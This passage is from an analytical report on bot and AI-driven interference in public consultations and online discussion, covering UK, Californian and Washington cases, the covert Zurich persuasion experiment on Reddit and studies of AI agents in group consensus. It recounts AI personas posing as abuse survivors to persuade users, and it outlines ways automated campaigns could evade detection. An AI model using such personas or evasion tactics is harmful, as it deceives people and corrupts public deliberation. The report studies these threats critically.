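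The button is an unlikely explanation for the responses classed as automated. A group with 90,000 real supporters would have had every reason to protest when the government called them fraudulent, and reports on the study mention no such protest. Vapers do respond to consultations in large numbers, however. *Disengaging from the stakeholders*, an opinion article in The Critic, describes a European Commission consultation on taxing vape liquid and nicotine pouches that drew 18,480 responses, overwhelmingly from consumers who opposed the tax. Even in the UK's cleaned data, 51% opposed restricting vape flavours and 47% supported it.

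The department may also have failed to exclude some automated responses. It says it excluded those it had "unambiguously identified" as automated, which suggests that doubtful ones stayed in. A spokesperson told the Guardian that the controls "worked effectively in this case", but it is not known how many automated responses they missed.

Maani and Gilmore could not identify a sender either. They write that the information they received does not allow them to attribute "source, intent or commercial sponsorship", but they describe the pattern as consistent with earlier tobacco industry efforts to manipulate consultations. This is weak evidence of industry involvement, because a campaign can be huge and entirely one-sided without any company behind it, as when a California student sent 7.7 million comments to the FCC in 2017.

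Several tobacco companies, including Japan Tobacco International and British American Tobacco, openly opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Responses to Public Consultations in the UK*. Yet of the respondents who declared links to the tobacco industry and answered the question about restrictions, 64% supported them. The form had no question about links to the vaping industry, whose sales were more directly at stake.

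### The label "AI bots"

Much of the press attributed the responses to artificial intelligence. Headlines included International Business Times UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses In Failed Bid* (2026) and Bowthorpe's *Most responses to smoking bill consultation 'generated by AI bots'* (2026). The Guardian reported that this was believed to be the first AI campaign organised to undermine health policy in Britain. But as Bot Mutiny points out, the paper refers to bots and automated responses and does not identify the technology. The department and the University of Bath also called the responses automated, without mentioning AI.

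The 90,833 responses classed as automated all ticked the same three boxes, which left no text for a language model to write. Submitting them would take only a short script, of a kind programmers wrote long before chatbots existed. Someone may have asked a chatbot for the script, but there is no evidence of that. The responses were therefore not AI personas. If one operator sent them all without real people's consent, they were a Sybil attack.

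According to the paper, this appears to be the first documented case of automated interference on this scale in an official consultation on health policy. Max Weiss's 1,001 comments on Idaho's Medicaid programme in 2019 were an earlier, much smaller case, and a language model did write those.

A European Commission consultation on tobacco rules led to a dispute over AI-written responses. The Dutch outlets Pointer and NOS reported that AI had generated about 30% of the responses, according to *Philip Morris rejects press claims it 'rigged' the EU tobacco consultation* (Torbidoni, 2026). Philip Morris had run a campaign with an online writing tool. *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules* (DutchNews.nl) reports that the company said it used standard AI settings to make the texts readable and denied steering anyone. A group of Dutch lung specialists complained that the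 tool helped opponents of regulation build their arguments but offered supporters no such help.

If real people used the tool and agreed to what it sent, their responses were AI-assisted comments, even if the assistance was one-sided, and "AI bots" is a poor description of them. The term also fits the British case poorly, because no people behind the responses have been identified and no text is available.

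### Plain packaging, where the crowd was a campaign

Maani and Gilmore cite as a precedent the UK's 2012 consultation on plain packaging for cigarettes, in which 665,989 of 668,433 responses (99.6%) came through campaigns. But campaign responses are not the same as bot responses, and not all of these campaigns came from the tobacco industry. The Department of Health's *Consultation on standardised packaging of tobacco products* reported strong views on both sides, and campaigns and petitions by several organisations.

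The result again depended on which responses officials counted. Almost two thirds of all respondents opposed plain packaging, but 53% of the 2,424 "detailed responses" that answered the question were in favour, according to JTI (2014), a submission by Japan Tobacco International. The company objected that some of these were one-line emails and that many of the supportive ones appeared to follow templates. It had an interest in the larger count, but the objection is reasonable because people who sign a campaign postcard, unlike bots, have preferences that should be counted.

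Large numbers of responses did not reliably decide the policy either. In July 2013 the government put plain packaging on hold, saying it wanted to see the effects of Australia's law. Woodhall (2013) rejected that explanation on behalf of Cancer Research UK in *Standardised tobacco packs shelved*. The trade magazine Convenience Store reported that a second consultation in 2014 drew 137,711 responses, 123,269 of them through the smokers' rights group Forest. The government still made the packaging regulations in 2015.

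### If every response had carried its own text

The sender in 2023 could have avoided duplicates by using a language model to fill in a few of the text boxes with a different story each time, such as that of a nurse who gave up cigarettes with disposable vapes or a shopkeeper in Hull who feared illegal sellers. Repeated wording has exposed other campaigns. *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text* (Davey, 2023) reports that 26% of individual vape users' submissions to an Australian consultation on vaping contained text from an industry campaign's template. *Attack of the bots* describes an online health survey in which 24 supposed participants gave the same answer to a question about how using apps made them feel.

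Unlike ticked boxes, written answers would also have entered the department's analysis of themes. The department used software to group individuals' written answers by their wording, and at least two officials then named the themes after reading a sample of quotations. The value of vapes for quitting smoking was already a main theme among opponents of restrictions. Thousands of answers from invented nurses would have made it look more common, and officials might have read some of their stories in the sample.

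The department's other clues concern how a response travels to the server, so better-written responses would not have hidden them. Researchers who surveyed residents about a hangar fire in Tustin, California, had to rely on similar evidence. *A Community-Based Assessment of Attitudes, Health Impacts and Protective Actions* reports that the bots in their survey gave sensible answers to open questions, but arrived in unexplained bursts, finished too fast and often started at the same moment.

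Blank answers are a less dependable sign of automation. In *Identifying and Analyzing Bot-Generated Responses in Online Health Care Surveys*, suspected bots left an average of 5% of questions blank, compared with 13% for probable humans, whereas those in the UK consultation skipped 68 of 71 questions. A filter for mostly blank forms would miss bots that answer most questions and flag people who care about only one issue.

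A determined operator can also disguise the technical traces, at some cost. A program that opens the form in an ordinary browser and clicks through every page will follow the survey flow. Services that route traffic through many home connections can supply the IP addresses. Maani and Gilmore recommend stronger screening and conflict-of-interest questions, and note that limits on submissions per IP address, or CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to stop programs), may make automated campaigns harder. Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos warned that such barriers also make it harder for real people to take part.

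High frequency is the easiest sign of automation to remove, because the operator only has to send responses more slowly. Real people sent about 500 responses a day over the 56 days of the consultation. An operator could have brought the question on disposable vapes to a tie by sending about 295 a day.

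## Disputed campaigns in Southern California and Washington State

The responses that the UK government rejected in 2023 were ticked boxes, and nobody outside government could ask the senders about them. Two disputed American campaigns, in 2025 and 2026, included names and contact details, so officials could ask the supposed senders whether they had taken part. An agency in Southern California did so and got five replies. In Washington State, both sides instead counted duplicate names and drew opposite conclusions.

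### The gas heater rules

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted on two rules meant to move households from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric heat pumps. According to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, heat pumps would have had to make up 30% of manufacturers' heater sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036. Gas heaters would have stayed legal, but manufacturers would have paid $50 to $500 for each gas appliance they sold. The district estimated that the cut in smog would save about 2,500 lives.

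The board rejected the rules 7 to 5 and sent them back to a committee. It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing them, while most items on its agenda draw only a handful of comments. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprinted Los Angeles Times investigation from February 2026, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that sells advocacy campaign software and advertises it as "AI-powered".

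Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He and its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, described the campaign in a sponsored article in the trade magazine *Campaigns & Elections*. Clevinger said the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region from its own database. Klink said CiviClick had guaranteed results for two rounds of outreach and met both targets early. He has not said who paid. He is a partner at the lobbying firm California Strategies, whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, a leading opponent of the rules.

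These figures are compatible with an honest campaign. If half a million people received a message and 20,000 emails came back, the response rate was 4%, or less if some people wrote in both rounds. The guarantee is harder to explain, since a company can't promise that strangers will write. But a company that knows its usual response rates might take the risk. The article was also an advertisement, so both men had a reason to exaggerate their results.

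The role of AI is unclear. Clevinger has denied using it in this campaign but confirmed that CiviClick offers clients AI tools to personalise messages. The district did not establish that AI wrote the emails, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026), a press release from an environmental group that supported the rules, refers to "more than 20,000 AI-generated comments", but no published evidence supports that description. Even if AI did generate the comments, it would remain unclear whether the residents had consented.

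Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. But the board was also under other pressure. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. The US attorney in Los Angeles, Bill Essayli, had warned the board that he would sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. A federal appeals court had already struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. About 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about costs. For the rules to pass, two of the seven members who voted no would have had to vote yes, and none of these accounts identifies a member who voted no because of the emails.

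### Three denials in five replies

District staff noticed that one email thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule his own agency had drafted, and that several others came from the same CiviClick address under different people's names. The shared address is weak evidence, because a platform that sends mail for its users may use one account for all of it. The thank-you email suggests that its supposed author had not read it closely, but many people who sign form letters don't read them closely either.

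The district's cybersecurity team then contacted 172 people whose names were on the emails (Planning Magazine gives roughly 175). Of the five who replied, two said they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about it.

Three out of five is 60%, but with so few replies the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%, or from about 3,000 to 19,000 false emails out of 20,000. True shares outside that interval would make this result unlikely. If 15% of all the supposed senders would deny writing, five chosen at random would include three or more deniers only about 2.7% of the time. If 95% would deny it, five would include three or fewer deniers only about 2.3% of the time. The replies also don't show that most of the emails were false, since three or more denials in five replies would come up half the time if exactly half of the senders would deny writing.

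That interval also understates the uncertainty, because it treats the five people who replied as a random sample, and 167 others never answered. The share of false emails among the 172 people contacted could be anywhere from 1.7% (3 people), if all 167 sent their emails, to 98.8% (170 people), if none did. It is hard to tell in which direction the missing replies bias the estimate. People whose names were misused may be angry enough to reply, but they may also delete a message about an email they have never heard of, and invented people cannot reply. The district said that it could not draw a conclusion about the whole batch.

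Asking more people in the same way would not fix this. To estimate the share of false emails to within five percentage points, the district would need about 377 replies. At the response rate it got, it would have to contact about 13,000 people, and it would still hear only from those inclined to answer. It would do better to pick 200 names at random from the full list and try to reach each person by email, phone and post. Suppose it reached 160 of them and 96 denied writing. The share of false emails among the 200 would then be between 48% and 68%, whatever the other 40 would have said, and sampling error would add about seven points of uncertainty. Staff should find the phone numbers and addresses independently, because an operator who invents a resident can also create an email account for her and answer from it.

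Someone who had clicked a button to send a letter that CiviClick drafted would honestly answer no if asked "Did you write this?" Staff would therefore need to show people the text and ask separately whether they had seen it, whether they had agreed to send it and whether they hold the view it expresses. They would also need to ask within days, before people forget.

CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate AI* describes a different approach by supporters of the rules, a search tool that lets residents look for their names among the comments and report any they did not send. The tool can help identify more victims, which would help a prosecutor, but it cannot be used to estimate the share of comments sent without consent, because its users are mostly people who already suspect their names were misused.

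CiviClick's records could answer the question much faster than any survey if they show who clicked what and when, but getting them would probably take a formal investigation. In March 2026, 22 state and local elected officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to open one. Takemura reported that month that no formal investigation had begun, and none appears to have been announced since. Nastri told his board in March that the district was considering a "more aggressive" check and a secure portal for comments. The affair prompted Senate Bill 1159, California's 2026 law on who counts as a member of the public.

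### Similar complaints in the Bay Area and North Carolina

While air regulators around San Francisco were considering their own air pollution rules, the Common Sense Coalition sent them emails through a similar platform, Speak4. The Bay Area Council, a business group, organised the coalition. A watchdog, the Energy and Policy Institute, obtained 85 of the emails through a records request. Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026) says the San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least 10 of the named senders had not consented. One of them, Anthony Clewis, called his letter "forged".

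At least 10 of the 85 emails, or about 12%, were false. This result is firmer than the one from Southern California because that minimum applies to the whole batch, regardless of who answered. Whether the other 75 were false is unsettled, although Green (2026) writes in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that none of the 85 came from concerned locals.

Green also found that the oil company Chevron, a member of the Council, gave the Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The Chronicle had already reported on the emails in March, so the payment is poor evidence that Chevron paid for them, though it may have supported the Council's later campaigning. The Council did not answer questions about the payment's purpose. In the spring, the air district's staff recommended delaying a rule on gas water heaters by a year.

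The North Carolina case is the only one where the dispute over consent became public. In July 2025, the seven commissioners of Forsyth County began receiving emails supporting a gas pipeline expansion by the Williams Companies. Soraghan (2025), in *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline*, reports that one commissioner, Dan Besse, put the number at 1,000 to 1,500. When Besse and the board's chairman, Don Martin, replied to some of the emails, constituents said they hadn't sent anything and didn't know what the commissioners were talking about.

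A Williams representative said in an email that residents had completed the steps on a web page and sent the messages themselves, and that "it's possible someone might forget they submitted a letter". Mike Atchie, who handles community relations for Williams, told the commissioners that the company had asked unnamed groups to contact them. He said the senders had opted in "on a holistic basis of energy infrastructure", but did not confirm that each sender had agreed to a message about this pipeline.

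If Atchie is right, these emails fall between assisted writing and false attribution. The people were real and had once agreed to something, perhaps to support gas or cheap energy in general. But a commissioner who reads "I support this project" above a constituent's name can't tell whether the constituent has heard of the project. A call-back check that recorded only yes or no would miss this middle case.

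CiviClick delivered these emails too, and Clevinger described the company as "a conduit" for a client he could not name. According to Carolina Political Review's *A Fossil Fuel Company Attempted to Fake a Grassroots Movement. It backfired* (2025), CiviClick advertises that legislative staff are 86% less likely to flag messages from its AI generator as form emails. The Forsyth emails were nearly identical, so either the client didn't use the generator or it worked badly.

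The campaign failed. Besse had doubted he could find four votes for a resolution against the pipeline, but in August the board of four Republicans and three Democrats passed one unanimously. It opposed the pipeline on safety and environmental grounds, and Besse said the emails "sure didn't help" Williams. The commissioners learned of the problem by writing back to a few constituents, which the air district's board members apparently did not do before their vote.

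The complaints in these three cases concern messages sent in real people's names without their approval, as happened with the lead generators in the 2017 net neutrality docket. No one has shown that any of the senders were invented.

### Washington's income tax sign-ins

Washington's legislature lets people register a position on a bill before a committee hearing without testifying. They enter a name, an address and contact details in an online form and choose "pro" or "con". The form includes a CAPTCHA, according to GeekWire, but The Spokesman-Review's *State senator, former congressman among those who allege fraudulent opposition* (2026) found no sign that anyone checks whether the details are true.

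The bill at issue in February 2026 was SB 6346, a 9.9% tax on personal income above $1 million. Opponents signed in against it in record numbers, and Republican politicians cited the totals as proof that the public did not want the tax. On February 23, the day before the House hearing, Invest in Washington Now, a group that favours the tax, held a press conference to dispute the totals. Its *Millionaires Tax Supporters Say “CON” List Padded With Falsified Names, Identity Impersonations* reported more than 100 confirmed cases in which someone had signed in a supporter as an opponent. The victims included Victoria Hunt, a state senator who co-sponsored the bill, former congressman Derek Kilmer, and Larry Delaney, president of the teachers' union. Adam Glickman, an officer of a care workers' union, learned that someone had signed him in at 4:32 a.m.

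The group also counted duplicate names. The table shows these counts beside the totals that KVI (2026), a talk-radio station, published with the results of a check by Let's Go Washington, which opposes the tax. The Senate "pro" figure comes from KUOW's *Supporters claim fraudulent sign-ins made Washington's proposed 'millionaire's tax' look unpopular* (2026), and the House "pro" figure is an estimate from the public sign-in data.

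| | Senate hearing | House hearing |
|---|---|---|
| "Con" sign-ins | 61,359 | 115,028 |
| Duplicates, by the pro-tax group's count | 15,573 | 22,251 |
| "Con" sign-ins without those duplicates | 45,786 | 92,777 |
| "Con" sign-ins that the anti-tax group says it verified | 53,430 | 101,062 |
| "Pro" sign-ins | about 19,000 | about 11,000 |

Even without any of the duplicates that the tax's supporters had found by then, opponents lead by more than two to one in the Senate and eight to one in the House. The two sides' figures for genuine opponents in the House differ by less than 10%.

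Republican legislators' own count found just over 100,000 "con" sign-ins with unique email addresses, according to Citizen Portal's *GOP leaders decry proposed income tax, point to disputed sign-in irregularities* (2026), an AI-written summary of their press conference. Counting unique addresses excludes repeat sign-ins from the same address, but it doesn't rule out a Sybil attack, because the form accepts any address and one person can make up thousands.

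### What duplicates and timing can show

The pro-tax group treated the duplicates as a sign of padding, and some coverage soon called them fake. But a name can appear twice for ordinary reasons. Unmitigated Risk's *Duplicates Are Not the Problem*, a post on a technology blog, points out that the form did not confirm that a sign-in had gone through, so people tried again. Washington also has about 800 residents named John Smith. Duplicates are a poor way to inflate a count because they are the first thing anyone looks for. House staff found them with "a quick control f", as the finance committee's chair, April Berg, put it in FOX 13 Seattle's *WA lawmakers review duplicate sign-ons on millionaires tax bill*.

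The group's other clue was that many sign-ins had arrived within seconds of each other. The House list held 123,289 records after about five days, or one every 3.5 seconds on average, so nearly every sign-in arrived within seconds of another. The timing is stronger evidence in the case of the impersonated supporters, because if the names of several leaders of one union came in one after another, someone was probably working through a list.

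The impersonations were therefore real and may well have been coordinated, but they were a tiny part of the total. A hundred false names add about 0.1% to a count of 115,028. Signing in the bill's own co-sponsor was also likely to be discovered, so a prank or harassment seems at least as likely as an attempt to change the totals. But well-known people are the most likely to hear that their names are on a list, so the confirmed cases are a minimum and a poor guide to how many lesser-known residents someone signed in without their knowledge.

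The same blogger had earlier applied identical tests to both sides in Unmitigated Risk's *The Data Doesn't Support the Narrative* (2026) and argued that the first news reports had got the story wrong. Removing names that appeared only at night left about 90,000 opponents and 9,100 supporters. The oddest batch was 934 "pro" sign-ins that arrived between 1 and 6 a.m. on February 20, at a steady rate of nearly 190 an hour and with no repeated names.

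This was fairer than checking only one side of the list for problems, and the ten-to-one ratio holds up. The blog overstates the case against the overnight batch. In one of its tests, only 13.6% of the overnight names also appeared in the daytime, compared with about 86% for random draws from the whole "pro" list. But most people sign in once, so someone who signs in at 2 a.m. will be missing from the daytime records unless she shares a name with somebody else. Overnight opponents failed the same test, with an overlap of 21% to 25%.

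The blog also calls the absence of repeated names in the batch "statistically impossible", because it expected about 60 repeats. That estimate assumes the names came from a pool about as small as the list of supporters who had already signed in. By the blog's calculation, the finding would not hold if the pool contained 200,000 to 300,000 name combinations, and Washington has 7.8 million residents. Still, it is strange that nobody in the batch signed in twice, since roughly a tenth of all "pro" sign-ins repeated a name. Someone may have submitted a prepared list, but the public data cannot show who.

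KVI reported that sign-ins for the tax had mostly arrived during waking hours in India. The overnight batch was 8.4% of the "pro" sign-ins in the House data. Both camps used a real anomaly to dismiss the other side's supporters.

A call-back check would have been easier here than in Southern California, because the question was simpler. Even if every "pro" sign-in was genuine, real opponents outnumbered supporters as long as more than about one in ten of the 115,028 "con" sign-ins were genuine too. Staff could have picked 100 "con" names at random and tried to reach them. If only 10% of the list were genuine, a sample of that size would contain 20 or more genuine names about 0.2% of the time. Twenty confirmations would therefore have been enough to show that real opponents outnumbered supporters, even if the other 80 people never answered. Washington already uses statistical sampling to check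 signatures on ballot petitions (Lynnwood Times, 2026).

### When real people are called bots

Even if every sign-in had been valid, the list would not have measured public opinion. Washington Senate Republicans' *NEWSFLASH* acknowledges that Republicans had led a call for people to sign in against the tax, and KUOW observes that sign-ins mostly show how well groups can mobilise their members. Invest in Washington Now cites polls with more than 60% support for the tax. Those polls are consistent with 90,000 genuine opponents, who would be about 1.6% of the state's registered voters. Unmitigated Risk's *The Signal They Chose to Ignore* replies that a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 0.33%. That margin does not apply here because these people chose to take part.

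Some legislators came close to saying that the sign-ins were genuine but unrepresentative. House Speaker Laurie Jinkins said she advises members to focus "less on numbers and more on quality of engagement". Finance Chair April Berg was much harsher. In Washington State House Democrats' *Finance Chair April Berg on Public Comment Manipulation on the Millionaire’s Tax*, she reported "potentially tens of thousands of instances of fraudulent or duplicate data", which put people who had clicked twice in the same category as forgers. She told those responsible that they had "called into question every sign in on this bill".

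Most of the people who signed in had probably done nothing wrong, and they had few other ways to object because the bill's emergency clause prevented a referendum. Some had evidently heard the talk of bots, because FOX 13 Seattle found remarks such as "definitely not a bot" next to names on the list. A month later, *Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments* (Wilson, 2026) described the campaign as apparently the first driven by an AI-backed system. No public evidence supports that claim either, and a sign-in, like the UK's ticked boxes, needs no written text.

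Bernard Dean, the House's chief clerk, said in February that his office was investigating and planned to improve the system. He does not appear to have published any findings. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The bill passed the House on March 9 despite the sign-ins and, according to BillTrack50, took effect on June 11.

About a hundred crude forgeries made a committee chair doubt more than 100,000 sign-ins. Someone could deliberately discredit a genuine campaign this way, by adding false names that the other side was sure to find. Nothing indicates that this happened in Washington. If the legislature kept its server logs, they might show whether the impersonations came from one place.

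## Experiments with AI participants in human discussions

In the disputed American campaigns, people argued about who had sent the messages, and nobody could measure whether the messages had changed anyone's mind. Experimenters can come closer to measuring this because they know which participants are AI. The best-known attempt used people who did not know they were in an experiment.

### The covert test on r/changemyview

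r/changemyview is a discussion group on Reddit with almost 4 million users. Someone posts an opinion, other people argue against it, and the original poster awards a "delta" to any comment that changed their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments there through accounts that looked like those of ordinary users. The group's rules prohibit AI-generated comments.

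The researchers have stayed anonymous, but they described their method in a draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). It worked as follows:

1. Software discarded posts that needed knowledge of events after 2023.
2. It assigned each remaining post at random to one of three treatments. In the generic treatment, the AI models saw only the post. In the personalised treatment, they also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the "community aligned" treatment, the reply came from a model trained further on comments that had won deltas.
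3. The models wrote 16 candidate replies, and an AI judge chose one in a knockout tournament.
4. One of the accounts posted the winner, usually about 15 minutes after the original post. A researcher read every comment to check that it was not harmful.

Willison reports in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the instructions let the model make up a persona with past experiences. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one account that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another that criticised Black Lives Matter "as a Black man", and a third that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. None of these people existed, so the accounts were full AI personas.

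The researchers disclosed 34 accounts, according to Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded*. Sources differ on the number of comments. The draft reports comments on 1,061 posts but describes the experiment as still running. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives 1,783 comments, and the archive that the group's moderators later released contains 1,532, from 33 accounts.

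In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used an AI model to classify the comments in that archive. The model classified 42.9% as claiming an identity in the first person and 46.1% as referring to an identity of the person they were answering. The second figure is a poor measure of tailoring, because the paper's examples include a comment that merely mentions teenagers and another about Abrahamic religions. Only posts in the personalised treatment involved a profile of the reader, and these were about a third of the total if the random assignment was even.

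The 1,532 comments were spread over 1,515 threads, so two personas rarely appeared in the same discussion. The experiment therefore tested how a single AI persona can affect an individual reader, not the effect of an AI swarm or a false majority.

### An 18% success rate and its baseline

The AI's personalised comments received a delta 18.0% of the time, its generic ones 16.8% and its community-aligned ones 9.0%. The draft compares these rates with 2.7% for comments by human users and concludes that the AI was three to six times as persuasive.

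This comparison leaves out more than half of the data, because the researchers excluded every post that its author or a moderator later deleted, leaving 478 of 1,061 comments. If people who ignored the replies were more likely to delete their posts, excluding those posts would raise the success rate, and it is unclear from the draft whether the human baseline also excludes them. However, the exclusions can't explain the whole gap. If the three treatments were about equal in size, the 478 comments won about 70 deltas. Even if all 583 comments on deleted posts had failed, the rate would have been 6.6%, still more than twice the human rate. The Decoder reports a total of 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, or 7.7%.

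The human baseline is a more serious problem, because the researchers did not randomly assign posts to human or AI writers. They compared the best of 16 AI drafts with whatever people wrote, including hasty replies. The AI comments also went only to posts that an older model could answer without recent news. Most of these comments arrived early, although the draft reports that the results hold after adjusting for the time of posting. The comparison with experienced users is fairer, although they also chose which posts to answer. The generic treatment would have ranked above about 96% of people who had already earned at least 30 deltas and had commented at least 30 times in the previous year.

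Random assignment allows a fair comparison between the AI treatments, and that comparison provides little evidence that tailoring comments to the reader made them more persuasive. The persuasion rate was 1.2 percentage points higher with profiling than with generic comments. With about 160 posts in each treatment, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from roughly −7 to +10 points, so profiling may have helped noticeably, had no effect or made the comments less persuasive. The experiment had no treatment in which the models were forbidden to invent identities, so it can't show how much their false claims to be survivors or shelter workers contributed.

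A delta is also a weak measure of changed opinion. Posters come to the group to have their views challenged, and awarding a delta is partly a courtesy. The researchers did not ask anyone a month later what they believed. Some posters may have been bots or trolls, and Pursuit notes that the study had no controls for this. The AI comments probably did better than typical human ones in this group, but it is unclear by how much or why.

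The draft adds that users never raised concerns that the comments might be AI-generated, and suggests that AI-powered botnets could blend into online communities. However, a Reddit spokesperson told Research Live, in *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, that the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers revealed them. Pursuit reports that Reddit removed 21 of the 34. Reddit has not published how it found them. A platform can see patterns in an account's behaviour that readers can't see from its text and public profile.

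### Consent, and the end of the study

The researchers contacted the moderators on March 17, 2025, and the moderators told the group on April 26. The moderators objected that the researchers had manipulated members without asking them, had profiled them, and had posed as trauma victims. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports a different concern from Sara Gilbert of Cornell University, that members might stop trusting that they are talking to people and the group could then no longer serve its purpose.

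The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study "unfeasible". They apologised for breaking the group's rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. The university at first supported publishing the study. It told the moderators that the insights were important and the risks minimal, though it had also given the principal investigator a formal warning.

Before the experiment, the university's ethics committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, according to the university's statement in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The advice was not binding. 404 Media also published the instruction given to the profiling model, which falsely stated that the Reddit users had given informed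 consent and told the model not to worry about privacy.

Feasibility does not fully justify the covert design. Full disclosure would have changed the result, because people who know that a study is about AI persuasion may well resist it. But researchers can recruit volunteers and tell them that some participants may be AI without saying which ones, as researchers did in a later experiment. They could also have asked the moderators, who told Retraction Watch that they are happy to help researchers who approach them beforehand. The study would have been somewhat less realistic, but the researchers could have interviewed the participants afterwards and included a proper human comparison, which the covert design lacked.

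Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the study "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then apologised in full, decided not to publish, and said they had permanently stopped using the data. The university promised to review such experiments more strictly in advance and to involve online communities in the review. The 18% figure comes from a short, anonymous draft that will probably never be peer reviewed.

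### Agreeing on a name for a shape

The Reddit personas each argued with one person. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when some members of a group trying to agree are AI agents.

The researchers recruited students at Chinese universities and put them in groups of 24 with varying numbers of AI agents. In each of 40 rounds, the software paired everyone at random. Both partners saw the same tangram, an abstract figure made of simple geometric pieces, and each described it in one English sentence. They then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two sentences were in meaning. Participants earned more for closer matches, so they had a reason to settle on a common description. They knew that a partner might be an AI, but not which partners were, or whether their group contained any.

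Chen and colleagues measured agreement by averaging the similarity between final descriptions across all 276 pairs in a group, adjusting for each person's habitual style. The last column of the table, calculated from the group sizes, shows how many of those pairs consisted of two agents.

| Humans | AI agents | Agreement in the last round | Change from the all-human group | Pairs of two agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
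| 24 | 0 | 0.695 | – | 0% |
| 21 | 3 | 0.751 | +8.0% | 1% |
| 16 | 8 | 0.534 | −23.1% | 10% |
| 12 | 12 | 0.594 | −14.5% | 24% |
| 6 | 18 | 0.725 | +4.3% | 55% |

A few agents helped the humans agree, but adding more made agreement harder. At 75% agents, agreement returned, but on a different kind of description. The group with three agents settled on descriptions with words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with 18 agents settled on words such as "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". Descriptions were scored from 0 to 1 on how far they compared the figure to something in the real world, and the average fell from 0.80 to 0.05.

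The recovery at 75% is less striking than it looks, because more than half of the pairs behind the score are two copies of the same model agreeing with each other, and only 5% are two humans. The six humans moved towards the agents' way of describing the figure more than the agents moved towards theirs. But a score of 0.725 doesn't mean the people in this group agreed with one another as much as those in the all-human group did.

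The agents' influence began with a shared vocabulary. All of them ran on the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, so their first descriptions were much more alike than those of the humans. Suppose a student calls the figure a rabbit. Her next human partner calls it a kneeling man, and the one after that a teapot, but every agent she meets mentions triangles and squares. She can't match all the humans, so the geometric description soon becomes the safest way to score points, even though no agent has tried to persuade her. The agents also changed their wording less than the humans did over the 40 rounds, which gave the humans a stable description to converge on.

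To test whether this steadiness mattered, Chen and colleagues ran further groups with eight agents. When they instructed the agents to keep their own descriptions, agreement fell another 9.6%, but the ratio of the agents' influence on the ideas in the final descriptions to their influence on the words rose from 0.60 to 1.30. When they told the agents to imitate their partners, agreement did not change significantly and the ratio fell to 0.34. Stubborn agents thus shaped more of what the group agreed on, but they also made agreement harder, which would be enough for someone who wants a deliberation to fail.

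A smaller version of the model, with 7 billion parameters instead of 32 billion, had much less influence. Agreement in that group was 0.725, slightly above the all-human group. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model's inability to describe the figure consistently from one round to the next. Both models are far behind those available in late 2026. If influence depends on consistency, newer models might influence groups more, but they may also adapt better to the people around them.

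Judging by the numbers of participants, each condition was a single group of 24. People in one group copy one another, so a chance event in an early round, such as a poor description of the figure becoming popular, can affect everyone. The paper's p-values, several below 0.001, can't show how much a second group under the same conditions would have differed. The dip with eight agents is the best supported result, because three groups with the larger model, each under different instructions, all ended well below the all-human group. The increase with three agents and the recovery with 18 were each observed in only one group.

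After the game, participants reviewed nine of their exchanges, guessed whether each partner had been a human or an AI, and rated how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. They rated descriptions from suspected AIs about 0.46 points lower on a five-point scale, after adjusting for how similar the descriptions were. Chen and colleagues see this reluctance as a protection that people lose when a system hides who is an AI. That is plausible, but participants made both judgements at the same time, and some may have called a description AI-written because they disliked it. In the group with 18 agents, people instead preferred descriptions they attributed to AI. Only six people were in that group, and those with the most agents around them also agreed least with the final description.

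### Majorities of AIs and of people

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, used questions that people have opinions about, whereas naming a figure is a coordination task with no right answer and only small payments at stake. They put 127 people from the UK and the US into a group chat with three agents running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Participants knew the agents were AI. Each discussed one factual claim and one question of values, such as a policy preference, and reported an opinion from −50 to +50 before the chat and after each of its four stages.

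In the majority condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In the minority condition, one agent opposed the participant and two agreed. In the diffusion condition, one agent opposed the participant at first, and the other two then changed sides one after the other.

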